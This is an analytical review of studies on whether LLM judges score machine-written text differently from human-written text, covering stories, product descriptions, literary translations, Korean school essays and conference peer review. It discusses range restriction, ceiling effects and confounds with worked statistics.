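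The two groups seem to have responded to different things. The experts' scores depended partly on which system had written a summary, while the crowd's scores varied with the news article but not with the system. As the judge model grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, its correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.06. The cause of this difference is uncertain, partly because only the experts had a second round in which they saw one another's scores.

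A comparison between human and machine text should therefore use the same raters for both. Correcting for inconsistent raters is not enough, since both groups in Narayanan's study were consistent.

Comparing a judge's agreement with the agreement between people can also give a different picture from JUDGE-BENCH. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) studied academic essays by second-language graduate writers. Pairs of human raters almost always agreed with each other more than an LLM agreed with a human. On chatbot answers, by contrast, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with one another. By this standard judges do worse on human text, but the two studies differ in task, raters and scoring method. (A later section covers judges' agreement with conference reviewers.)

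### Range restriction

A judge's correlation with human ratings also depends on how much the texts differ in quality. If the texts are all about equally good, small errors can put them in the wrong order. This effect, called range restriction, can make the same judge look good on one set of texts and poor on another.

Suppose that human raters measure quality exactly, so that the rating Q is a text's true quality, and that the judge's score is J = Q + e, where e is a random error unrelated to quality. The Pearson correlation between J and Q is then

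r = σ_Q / √(σ_Q² + σ_e²)

where σ_Q is the standard deviation of quality among the texts and σ_e is the standard deviation of the judge's error. Let σ_e be 0.5 points for every kind of text.

| Texts | σ_Q | σ_e | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human essays of very mixed quality | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 / √1.25 = 0.89 |
| Machine essays of similar quality | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 / √0.34 = 0.51 |

The judge's errors are equally large in both sets, about 0.4 points on average, but the correlations make it look much worse at judging machine text. Errors by the raters widen the gap. If their ratings also contain a random error with a standard deviation of 0.4, the correlations fall to 0.83 for human text and 0.31 for machine text.

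Kappa can also fall when one label is much more common than the other, even if raw agreement stays the same. Suppose a judge and a rater agree on 90 of 100 texts. If each calls half the texts acceptable, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. If each calls 90 of the 100 acceptable, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is only 0.44.

Researchers have suspected range restriction in real data. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) had several models answer questions from Japan's national school assessment, and both human raters and GPT-4o marked the open-ended answers. Across the models, their marks correlated at 0.90 in science and 0.60 in mathematics, but almost zero in Japanese. One reason the study gives is that the models all had human-marked accuracies of around 25% in Japanese, which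 left little difference for GPT-4o to detect. Japanese also had only four open-ended questions, which alone could have produced a low correlation. The problem can also occur at the top of the scale. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports that an LLM judge and 16 human experts both gave scores near the maximum, which left too little variation to compare ranks usefully.

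Range restriction may explain the JUDGE-BENCH result, though nobody has shown that it does. A conversation dataset that includes obviously mismatched replies has a wide range of quality, while competing translation systems may all produce decent translations. The differences among the machine datasets fit this explanation. GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.82 with raters' scores on GPT-3's solutions to mathematics problems, some of which were presumably right and others plainly wrong. For English-to-German translation, the correlation was 0.63 on the 2020 dataset and 0.22 on the 2023 one, perhaps because translation systems had become better and more alike. But the two translation datasets also had different raters and scales. Bavaresco and colleagues do not report how much the human ratings varied within each dataset, which is the first thing to check.

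Human texts can also vary less in quality than machine texts. If pupils in a class had similar marks, a judge's scores could correlate weakly with those marks even if the judge's errors were small.

Bunching scores near the middle of the scale can lower the judge's agreement with human raters further. If the judge in the earlier example, J = 1.5 + 0.5Q, also makes random errors of 0.5 points, its correlation on the mixed essays is 0.71, compared with 0.89 without bunching, because bunching halves the score differences between essays but doesn't reduce the errors.

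### The same legal cases from both sources

A fairer comparison uses the same task, rubric and raters for both sources. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) did this in *BenGER* with 15 exam-style German law cases. For each case, they selected one solution written by a person unaided, one written by a person with AI help and one written by an LLM. Three reviewers graded each solution out of 100 without knowing how it had been produced. The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, used the same rubric and also received a reference solution.

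| Solutions | Number | Judge's correlation with the reviewers' mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, half with AI help | 30 | 0.76 | 0.55 to 0.88 |
| LLM | 15 | 0.64 | 0.19 to 0.87 |

The intervals, calculated here from the sample sizes, overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance. But its direction matches JUDGE-BENCH, and two of the explanations for that result seem unlikely here. The judge's average score was within about half a point of the reviewers' average for both sources, so the judge did not favour LLM solutions overall. Range restriction is also unlikely, because the LLM solutions varied greatly in quality. Human graders gave Llama 4's solutions an average of about 20 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's about 78. However, the judge gave all 15 LLM solutions the same score on some parts of the rubric, so it missed differences that the reviewers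 may have seen.

Nagl and colleagues also used a stricter test of whether a judge could replace one of the five reviewers. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 passed it on human-written solutions, matching or beating three of the five. All six judges did worse on LLM solutions. But the test counts a reviewer as matched only if the result is statistically significant. That is harder to achieve with half as many LLM solutions as human ones, so part of the drop may come from the smaller sample.

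No one seems to have rerun JUDGE-BENCH with newer models, so this small study is the better guide to recent judges. Newer models do not always agree more with people. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which compared 54 judges, Mixtral 8x22B had a correlation of 0.879 with human ratings, while the newer GPT-4.5 had 0.874. These figures measure overall agreement, so the difference in agreement between human and machine text could still have changed.

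### Agreement on fiction

LitBench tests judges within one genre by asking them to pick the more popular of two human-written Reddit stories. Fein and colleagues presented every pair in both orders and used the prompts that worked best on a separate sample, so the judges had a good chance to do well. The table shows the results for judges without special training.

| Judge | Agreement with votes |
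|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.0% |
| o4-mini | 70.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1% |

These figures are well above the 50% expected from guessing but below the 85% that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 on chatbot answers. People's tastes in fiction probably differ more than their opinions of a factual answer, so the gap does not show that human authorship makes judging harder. Votes also depend on things other than quality, such as who happens to see a story. However, Fein and colleagues removed pairs with similar numbers of votes, which should have made the task easier.

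The researchers read 50 of the pairs and found that popular stories often had a surprising twist or a good joke, while many of the others were dry or confusing. Grammatical errors did not generally separate the two. A judge that mainly rewards polished language would therefore miss much of what these readers liked. Judges were also right more often when their explanations discussed the plot, which fits this pattern but does not prove that attention to plot improved their choices.

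Fein and colleagues also ran a smaller test on machine-written stories. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote 64 stories for each of 40 LitBench prompts, and the best of the trained reward models scored them. Between 10 and 13 paid readers then compared the top-scored and bottom-scored stories for each prompt. They chose the top-scored story 57% of the time and the bottom-scored one 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the readers no more often than chance. Both judges agreed with people less on machine stories than on human ones, where the reward model had scored 78% and Claude 73%.

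This is the same direction as in JUDGE-BENCH, now with stories as both the human and the machine text, but range restriction could again be part of the reason. Stories that similar models write for the same prompt may differ little in quality, and the reward model, rather than readers, had decided which were best and worst. Agreement was also measured differently. For human stories, the correct answer was the one with more votes, so a judge could reach 100%. For machine stories, the 57% is a share of individual choices. If readers had split 57 to 41 on every pair, even a judge that always picked the more popular story would have matched only 57% of their choices.

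## Scores for human and machine text on the same task

A judge can rank human texts well and still score them all too low, as Judge A did in the earlier example. The correlations in the previous section therefore can't show whether a judge favours machine text. To find that out, we need to measure the offset gap on human and machine texts from the same task. If the human texts are diaries and the machine texts are news summaries, a difference in scores may come from the genre.

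### Two ways to hold the task fixed

The offset gap can be rearranged to show what a study has to measure. With J and Q now standing for average scores,

offset gap = (J_machine − J_human) − (Q_machine − Q_human)

The gap is the judge's preference for machine text minus the human raters' preference for it. If the judge and the raters both score machine stories half a point higher than human ones, the gap is zero.

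In one design, people and models write separate texts for the same kind of assignment, and the same LLM judge and human raters score all of them. This keeps the genre, criteria and raters the same, but not the content, so machine-written stories, for example, may have better plots. Subtracting the raters' preference for machine text from the judge's corrects for such differences, but only as well as the raters can measure them.

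In the other design, a model rewords each human text but keeps its topic, facts and argument, so that mainly the wording and arrangement change. If the rewrite is exactly as good as the original, the raters' preference is zero, so the gap is the judge's score for the rewrite minus its score for the original. But a rewrite can also correct spelling, lose a detail or weaken a joke, and any of these changes may affect the score the text deserves. The design also can't show how a judge responds to plots or arguments that a machine invented, because the ideas are still a person's.

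Researchers can also rewrite machine text. Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban (*AI is Misled by GenAI*) reworded LLMs' answers to a creativity test to be less wordy while keeping the ideas, and scored both versions with automated metrics.

### Human and machine stories

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* uses human and machine stories written in response to different prompts from WritingPrompts, a dataset of stories by Reddit users. The researchers picked 100 human stories at random from the dataset, and five LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2) wrote 20 stories each.

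In total, 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions, producing 441 sets of ratings. The judge, an open-weight model called Llama 3.3 70B, scored each dimension in a separate conversation so that its score on one could not influence its score on another. Neither the readers nor the judge knew who had written each story. The table shows the average scores and the offset gaps, which were calculated for this report from those averages.

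| Dimension | Readers, human stories | Readers, machine stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, machine stories | Offset gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 | +0.55 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 | +0.45 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 | +0.45 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 | +0.38 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 | +0.32 |
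| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 | +0.27 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 | +0.26 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 | +0.23 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 | +0.17 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 | −0.01 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 | −0.23 |

Readers rated the human and machine stories nearly equally. The machine stories scored significantly higher only on elaboration (richness of detail) and authenticity (a genuine personal voice). The LLM judge scored the machine stories significantly higher on all 11 dimensions, and gave every machine story a 5 on six of those dimensions.

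The offset gap is positive for nine of the 11 dimensions and averages +0.26 across all of them. Rough 95% intervals, based on the published standard errors, lie entirely above zero for novelty, flexibility, fluency and authenticity. For overall creativity, the judge scored the machine stories 0.10 points higher than the human ones, and readers scored them 0.11 points higher. Only the judge's difference was statistically significant, and only because its scores varied much less. Comparing the two significance tests would therefore suggest a bias that does not appear in the averages.

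The judge also scored the human stories 0.50 to 1.75 points higher than readers did. Differences between the two scales may explain some of this gap. For readers, a 5 meant "excellent", while the judge's instructions defined a 5 as clear and strong evidence of the quality in question. A story that was clearly creative but not excellent could therefore get a 5 for creativity from the judge and a lower score from readers.

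### How the top of the scale limits the gap

A judge that has already given the human stories 4.90 can prefer the machine stories by at most 0.10 points, because no score can exceed 5. The largest possible offset gap is therefore

(5 − J_human) − (Q_machine − Q_human)

This is 0.10 − 0.11 = −0.01 for creativity and 0.14 − 0.37 = −0.23 for elaboration, matching the gaps in the table. The gap for elaboration would have been negative even if the judge had strongly preferred the machine stories, so it is not evidence that the judge favours human writing on that dimension. On all six dimensions where every machine story received a 5, the gap is as large as the scale allowed.

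The judge gave the human stories 4.20 for novelty, which left more room for a gap. It could have reached +0.65, and it was +0.55. The five dimensions on which the human stories averaged below 4.5 have gaps of +0.32 to +0.55, while the other six have gaps of −0.23 to +0.27. The judge may therefore favour machine stories about equally on many of these qualities, and the differences in the table may arise partly because the scale limits how large each gap can be.

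The ceiling also affects agreement between the judge and readers within each source. On the six dimensions where the judge gave every machine story the same score, its correlation with readers is undefined. On human stories, the Kendall correlation was highest for elaboration, at 0.31. It was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise, and it was not statistically significant for effectiveness, novelty, surprise or usefulness. These correlations would probably have been higher with more readers, since each story had only 2.21 on average and one reader's taste could change its score a lot.

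The judge's creativity scores also seemed to measure something different from readers' scores. Readers' scores were most closely related to qualities such as novelty, originality and surprise, while the judge's were most closely related to elaboration and not related to surprise. This suggests that the judge treated detail as a sign of creativity. This evidence is limited too, because the judge's creativity scores hardly varied.

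### Other differences between the stories

The human and machine stories answered different prompts, and the models were told to write between 200 and 500 words, while the Reddit users had no such limit. The judge's instructions included the story but not the prompt it answered, even though usefulness was defined as fitting the request. The gap in usefulness scores is therefore hard to interpret.

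Language is a bigger problem. About 91% of the readers were native Italian speakers, and they could read every story in Italian or English. Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories into Italian, while each model translated its own. Anyone who read a human story in Italian was therefore rating Gemini's prose along with the author's plot. Translation would have removed spelling mistakes and perhaps some of the author's style, which could explain why readers saw so little difference between the sources. The published averages combine both languages, so the size of this effect is unknown.

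The study calls the judge's behaviour self-preference, but none of the stories came from a Llama model. The result is better described as a preference for machine text in general, and it comes from a single judge much older than the models it judged.

### Perplexity and the judge's scores

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* also measured how predictable each story was. Across all 200 stories, the judge gave lower scores to less predictable ones on every dimension. The correlations were weak for surprise and creativity and moderate for novelty and originality. The originality result is odd because the judge's instructions defined originality as the rarity of a story's approach. A story can take a rare approach in ordinary wording, but one would hardly expect unpredictable wording to lower its score.

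Readers also gave lower scores to less predictable stories on almost every dimension, but the correlations were weak; the strongest was −0.23, for effectiveness. The trend was stronger in the judge's scores, as expected if the judge has a familiarity bias.

Combining human and machine stories could have produced some of this trend. If human stories are less predictable and the judge marks them down for some other reason, such as spelling mistakes, perplexity and scores will be negatively correlated even if perplexity has no effect. But the correlation was still mostly negative among human stories alone, so the source does not fully account for the trend. Among machine stories it was slightly positive, although on six dimensions the judge's scores did not vary. Readers also marked down the less predictable human stories, especially for fluency and effectiveness, so some of those stories may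 have been harder to read.

### Choosing between products, papers and films

Asking a judge to choose between two texts avoids the ceiling, because there is no top score. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) showed LLMs two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a model, and asked which item they would choose. The items were 109 products from a shopping website, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, saw each pair in both orders.

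The design controlled the content better for some types of item than for others. For products, GPT-4 reduced the seller's description to a list of facts, and a model wrote a new description from the list without seeing the seller's prose. For papers, the model read the whole paper except its abstract and wrote a new abstract of about the same length. Without a length limit, the machine abstracts were two to three times as long as the human ones. For films, the model received only the title and year, so its plot summary came from memory and may have contained different events.

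Machine descriptions might be better, which could explain why LLMs choose them. To check this, the researchers had 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, make the same choices without knowing who had written what. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) define AI–AI bias as the amount by which LLMs' preference for LLM text exceeds people's. This is the equivalent for pairs of the offset gap.

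| Machine text by | Item | People choosing the machine version | LLMs choosing the machine version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 36% | 89% | +53 points |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 61% | 78% | +17 points |
| GPT-4 | Films | 58% | 70% | +12 points |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 29% | 66% | +37 points |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 49% | 60% | +11 points |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 57% | 56% | −1 point |

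People and LLMs had opposite preferences in the product comparisons. In the paper and film comparisons, people also tended to prefer GPT-4's text, so the raw figures of 78% and 70% overstate the LLMs' bias.

Machine descriptions often exaggerated a product's merits, which may sway LLM judges more than people. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, tested this by removing the instruction to make the product attractive to buyers. GPT-4 chose its own descriptions 88% of the time with the instruction and 87% without it, so the instruction explains little of the preference.

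The way the researchers counted people's answers probably made the gap look larger. People could say they had no preference, while the LLMs had to choose. In the earlier version, people chose GPT-4's abstract 167 times and the human one 88 times, and had no preference 24 times. The researchers reported this as 60% for GPT-4, which includes the "no preference" answers in the total. Without them, the share is 65%. A similar correction to the later figures would reduce the gap for papers by about five points but barely change the 53-point gap for products.

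Position bias has the opposite effect, because it pulls the measured preference toward 50%. GPT-4 chose whichever film came first 73% of the time. Suppose a judge picks the first text regardless of content in 60% of cases, and picks the machine text 90% of the time in the other 40%. If each pair is shown in both orders, the judge will choose the machine text in 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 90% = 66% of cases. The LLMs' real preferences may therefore have been stronger than the table suggests.

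The human comparison is the weakest part of the study because six research assistants poorly represent shoppers or scientists. A larger group probably wouldn't eliminate the 53-point gap, but it could eliminate the gaps of 11 and 12 points.

### Machine rewrites of search results

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) found no such preference when an LLM judged search results. Search engine developers increasingly use LLMs instead of people to judge how relevant each result is to a query. The study used 4,000 pairs of a query and a web passage, with 1,000 at each of four relevance levels assigned by human assessors. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote every passage, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the relevance of both versions.

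If the judge had favoured machine prose, the rewrites should have received higher labels. They received slightly more low ones.

A second test used whole lists of results. The researchers put passages in the best possible order according to the human labels, then had Gemini 1.5 Pro label them again. They scored each list with NDCG@10, which measures how relevant the first ten results are and gives more weight to those near the top. The maximum score is 1. On one set of queries, the lists scored 0.883 with the original passages and 0.868 with the rewrites. On the other, they scored 0.818 with the originals and 0.825 with the rewrites. Neither difference was statistically significant.

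These tests assume that rewriting a passage did not change its relevance. Human assessors in an earlier study found that it generally did not, but nobody checked these rewrites. If some rewrites lost the detail that answered the query, they deserved lower labels, and the similar scores could hide a small preference for machine prose.

The same judge also showed a bias towards a ranking made by a language model. When people's labels were used to score the lists for one set of queries, the ideal order received 0.892 and an order chosen by Gemini 1.5 Flash received 0.747. With the judge's labels, the ideal order received 0.864 and Flash's received 0.947. All the passages were in their original wording, so the judge was not responding to machine prose. Its labels seem to have matched Flash's decisions about which passages answered a query, including the mistaken ones.

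### Literary translation

In literary translation, a human and a machine work from the same original, so both texts have the same plot, characters and order of events. Only the wording should differ, and readers care about it.

*AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) compared published English translations of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels with translations by a system built from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Fifteen keen readers each read the openings of two novels in both versions, about 30 pages per version, without knowing which was which. After a day's break, they compared the versions again in passages of about 300 words.

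Readers preferred the human translation in 522 of 772 passage comparisons (68%). For whole excerpts, they preferred it in 19 of 30 comparisons, which could be due to chance. Preferences varied greatly between books, and for one novel readers chose the machine translation in 88% of passages.

The LLM judge was LiTransProQA, which here used Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer a series of questions about each translation. It gave the machine translations an average of 0.996 out of 1 and the human ones 0.920. Its scores had a Kendall correlation of −0.124 with readers' preferences, so it tended slightly to give higher scores to the versions that readers liked less. The offset gap has no exact size because readers and judge used different scales, but it must be positive, since the judge scored the machine translations higher and readers preferred the human ones.

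Part of the judge's preference may come from how the machine translations were made. The translation system checked its own drafts with a modified version of LiTransProQA and revised those with major problems. The machine translations had therefore been revised using a test much like the one later used to score them, while the human translations had not. This can't be the whole explanation, because two other automatic metrics that the system did not use, MetricX-QE and COMETKiwi, also gave the machine translations higher scores. All three metrics compare a translation with the original text, while the readers saw only the English. A translator who departs from the original to make an English sentence work may please readers but score lower on these metrics.

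Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, found an even larger disagreement with a different judging method. GEMBA-MQM prompts an LLM to find and classify the errors in a translation. It rated professional human translations above the best machine ones in only 9.6% of cases, compared with 94.4% for professional translators who gave each version an overall rating. (The remaining 90.4% need not all be preferences for the machine, since they can include ties.)

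Students who marked errors under MQM, the scheme that GEMBA-MQM follows, also often failed to prefer the human translation, rating it higher in about 42% of cases. When the same students picked the best and worst versions instead, the figure rose to just over 80%. MQM deducts five points for a major error and one for a minor error but gives no credit for beautiful writing, so a literal translation without mistakes gets the highest possible score. The judge's preference for machine translations may therefore come partly from its instructions. The gap between the judge and human raters also depends on who the raters are. The judge preferred the human translation about 85 percentage points less often than the professionals did, but only about 32 points less often than the students who marked errors.

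### Why the results differ

Judges probably favoured machine text in some of these studies and not in others partly because the scoring criteria differed. Relevance depends mainly on content, and a passage that gives the boiling point of ethanol still answers a question about it after a model rewrites it. The German law cases in the previous section fit this explanation, since the judge could check content against a reference solution and did not favour LLM solutions overall. A judge has no such check when scoring a story's novelty, so wording can have more influence.

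The product experiment fits less well. Which product to buy is not a question about style, yet LLMs chose GPT-4's descriptions far more often than people did. This may be because the judge had to choose between two identical products, with only the wording of the descriptions to tell them apart.

A small preference can have a large effect on such choices. Suppose that machine wording adds 0.1 points to a judge's impression of a text, and that its impressions of equally good texts vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1. If it has to choose between a human text and an equally good machine text, it will pick the machine text about 76% of the time. If it instead gives each text a whole-number score from 0 to 3, as in the search experiment, both texts in most pairs will get the same score and the preference will hardly be visible. A judge that picks the machine text in 89% of pairs would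 therefore not necessarily score human texts much lower on a scale.

Forced choices about style do not always favour machine text. *The human-authorship halo* used 30 passages from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells the same trivial story in 99 styles, such as a sonnet, a dream and Cockney slang. GPT-4 wrote a version of each passage, and 13 models and 556 people chose which of the two better matched the named style. Without authorship labels, people chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time and the models chose it 49.4% of the time. The pairwise gap was therefore about −6 points, meaning the models favoured machine text slightly less than people did. With 14 models as writers, the model judges chose the machine version 54.5% of the time, but no people judged those texts.

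The question the judges were asked may explain the result. A judge choosing the better Cockney monologue can't simply reward smooth standard prose, because odd spelling and slang are part of what it was asked to look for. Queneau's book is also famous, so the judges may have seen these passages in pretraining.

The average also hides differences between styles. For the science fiction version, the models chose GPT-4's passage in 30 of 38 unlabelled comparisons, while people chose it in 15 of 30. Queneau's version is full of invented alien words, while GPT-4 mostly moved the same events to a space station. Preferences for Queneau's versions of other exercises must have offset this result, so a judge with no overall preference for machine text may still favour it in a particular genre.

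## Telling a judge's preference from a real difference in quality

When an LLM judge scores machine text higher than human text, the judge may be biased or the machine text may be better. The offset gap can distinguish these explanations only when people have scored both sources, as in the story study. Without people's scores, quality is a confounder, meaning a factor that differs between the sources and also affects the judge's scores.

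### Korean school essays

Human readers sometimes prefer machine writing by a wide margin. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, analysed the scores that three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature gave to 30 argumentative essays. School pupils wrote six of the essays, and GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 wrote six each. Out of 100 points, the LLM essays averaged 71.8 and the pupils' essays 53.4. If an LLM judge had given the same scores, its offset gap would have been zero even though it scored machine text 18 points higher.

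The rubric had 16 criteria. The table shows those with the largest differences in each direction.

| Criterion | Maximum | Pupils | LLMs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage | 10 | 5.28 | 10.00 | +4.72 |
| Register suited to the genre | 5 | 1.39 | 4.86 | +3.47 |
| Paragraph structure | 5 | 2.11 | 4.58 | +2.47 |
| Sentence construction | 10 | 7.00 | 9.15 | +2.15 |
| Sufficient evidence | 5 | 1.89 | 3.94 | +2.06 |
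| Creative wording | 10 | 1.39 | 0.64 | −0.75 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 5 | 3.89 | 2.71 | −1.18 |
| Creative content | 10 | 4.44 | 1.39 | −3.06 |

Spelling and register accounted for 8.19 points of the LLM essays' 18.35-point lead. Every reader gave every LLM essay full marks for spelling, because essays get all 10 points under the rubric if fewer than 1% of their words contain errors. Without spelling and register, the LLM essays would still lead by about 10 points out of 85. They led by 9.1 points out of 30 on the six criteria for thesis, evidence and counterarguments.

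The rubric gives half its points to expression, far more than the official framework the readers adapted, but this weighting does not explain the LLMs' lead. The lead grew to about 23 points when Park and Han weighted content, organisation and expression equally. The pupils still did better on some criteria, which the total does not show. An LLM judge that scored only creativity should not reproduce the LLMs' overall lead.

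The size of the gap is uncertain because only six of the essays were by pupils, two from each of three school levels. The LLM essays scored 24.8 points higher than the pupils' at elementary level but only 8.6 points higher at high-school level. The readers used the same rubric throughout, and the pupils' average rose from 42.5 at elementary level to 64.0 at high-school level. Models told to write like elementary pupils still averaged 67, so they probably wrote above that level. The quality difference between human and machine essays therefore depends heavily on who wrote the human ones.

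The readers also knew which kinds of author were in the study. In an earlier phase, they had learned who wrote a different set of essays, discussed the features they noticed and helped to write the rubric. Nobody told them who had written the 30 essays they scored, but they recorded a guess for each one. A reader who thought a child had written an essay may have scored it differently. The rubric may also emphasise features that separate pupils from LLMs, because the readers based it partly on what they had noticed in the earlier essays.

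The readers agreed well on total scores, with an intraclass correlation (1 for perfect agreement) of 0.82 for their average. They agreed much less on the qualities where pupils scored higher than the models, with correlations of 0.41 for creative content and 0.23 for natural phrasing. One reader found the pupils' phrasing more natural than every model's, while another found it less natural than every model's. A judge's measured offset on natural phrasing would therefore depend on which reader's scores it was compared with.

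### Machine papers under machine review

Two studies of peer review show how hard it is to rule out quality as an explanation for a judge's scores. In *LLM-REVAL*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had LLMs write whole research papers and review them. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) used real conference reviews, which gave them many human scores but no control over who used an LLM.

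Li and colleagues took 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, ten on each of ten topics. Two DeepSeek models wrote matching papers from the same keywords. An LLM then acted as three reviewers, an author who replied to them, and an area chair who summed up the reviews. The researchers averaged the seven ratings, each from 1 to 10.

| Reviewing model | Human papers | Machine papers | Difference | Human paper won | Machine paper won |
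|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | +0.33 | 19% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | +0.17 | 19% | 42% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | +0.14 | 29% | 43% |

All three models scored the machine papers higher than the human ones. Judges favoring models from their own developer does not explain the pattern, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes from the same developer as the models that wrote the machine papers, and its score gap was only half of GPT-5.5's.

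The judges were moderately good at reviewing human papers. On a separate set of 100 ICLR submissions, GPT-5.5's scores correlated at 0.53 with the human reviewers' scores. Half of those submissions were clear rejections and half were clear acceptances, so the correlation would probably be lower on ordinary submissions, which differ less in quality. In the main experiment, the real reviewers of the 100 human papers gave them an average score of about 5.41 and GPT-5.5 gave them 5.44, so its source offset for human papers was nearly zero. The offset gap is unknown because no human reviewers scored the full set of machine papers.

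Li and colleagues collected human preferences for the 15 pairs in which the LLM judges gave the machine paper its largest leads, about 0.8 points on average. Two annotators judged each pair without knowing who had written the papers. They preferred the human paper in 17 of the 30 judgments (56.7%) and the machine paper in 10 (33.3%), with three ties. This suggests that the LLM judges were wrong about these pairs, but the sample is small. If people had no overall preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time, even if all the judgments were independent.

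The choice of pairs also exaggerates the disagreement. Every judge makes random errors, and its most extreme scores tend to be off in the direction that made them extreme. Suppose an unbiased judge scores pairs of human and machine papers that are equally good on average. The score differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.5, and half of their variance reflects quality and half is error. The 15 pairs out of 100 with the largest machine leads will then have an average lead of about 0.8 points, of which only 0.4 reflects quality. Annotators would seem to disagree with this judge even though it favours neither source.

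But selection alone should not reverse the preference. In this example, people would still tend to prefer the machine papers in the selected pairs. The 17 to 10 split is therefore some evidence of a preference for machine papers, but we can infer little from it about the other 85 pairs.

Some details of the human check could have affected the result in either direction. Three of the 13 annotators were co-authors of the study. All the annotators read the papers without figures, references or appendices, which may have made the human-written papers in particular look incomplete.

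### Results that nobody obtained

The writing model predicted the experimental results in the machine papers, because running the experiments would have cost too much. Li and colleagues capped each improvement at the size reported in the matching human paper, so the machine papers couldn't win by claiming larger improvements. Invented results can still be tidier than real ones, for example by showing an improvement on every test. If the judges rewarded tidy results, their preference for the machine papers may have had little to do with the prose.

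The human and LLM papers also differed in their ideas, because they were matched only by keywords. Some of the human papers exposed weaknesses or risks of existing methods, whereas the LLMs tended to propose something positive. To test whether this difference affected the judges' scores, Li and colleagues paired human papers about limitations with human papers about new methods that real reviewers had scored the same. GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro each scored the papers about limitations 0.475 points lower, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored them 0.313 points lower.

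This comparison controls for quality better than the main one, because people wrote all the papers and the two papers in each pair had equal human scores. It suggests that the judges undervalue a type of contribution that was more common among the human papers. Part of the apparent preference for machine papers may therefore be a preference for optimistic topics.

Comparing human papers with polished versions of the same papers controls for differences in ideas and results. When an LLM rewrote 40% of the text, paragraph by paragraph and keeping the content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. This shows that wording alone can raise a paper's score. The 0.25 increase is not simply a share of GPT-5.5's preference for machine papers, though, because the starting score differs from GPT-5.5's average of 5.44.

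Whether the increase is a bias depends on whether the papers became better. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) asked 20 researchers in language processing to compare passages from papers with versions that GPT-3.5 had improved. Two researchers compared each pair and rated their preference on several qualities.

| Quality | Preference for the LLM version, in standard deviations |
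|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.38 |
| Excitement | 0.26 |
| Authenticity | 0.12 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.10 (not significant) |

Peer reviewers normally consider clarity of presentation, so some of the extra 0.25 points may have been deserved. The two studies used different models and texts, and a preference for one paragraph cannot be converted into a number of points for a whole paper.

### Reviews at real conferences

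Sharma and colleagues collected more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three machine-learning conferences, ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They classified a text as LLM-assisted if its vocabulary suggested that an LLM had produced more than 15% of it. The judges in this study are therefore mostly people who had some help from an LLM and could change or ignore its suggestions. The table shows the average ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025.

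| | Human review | LLM-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| LLM-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

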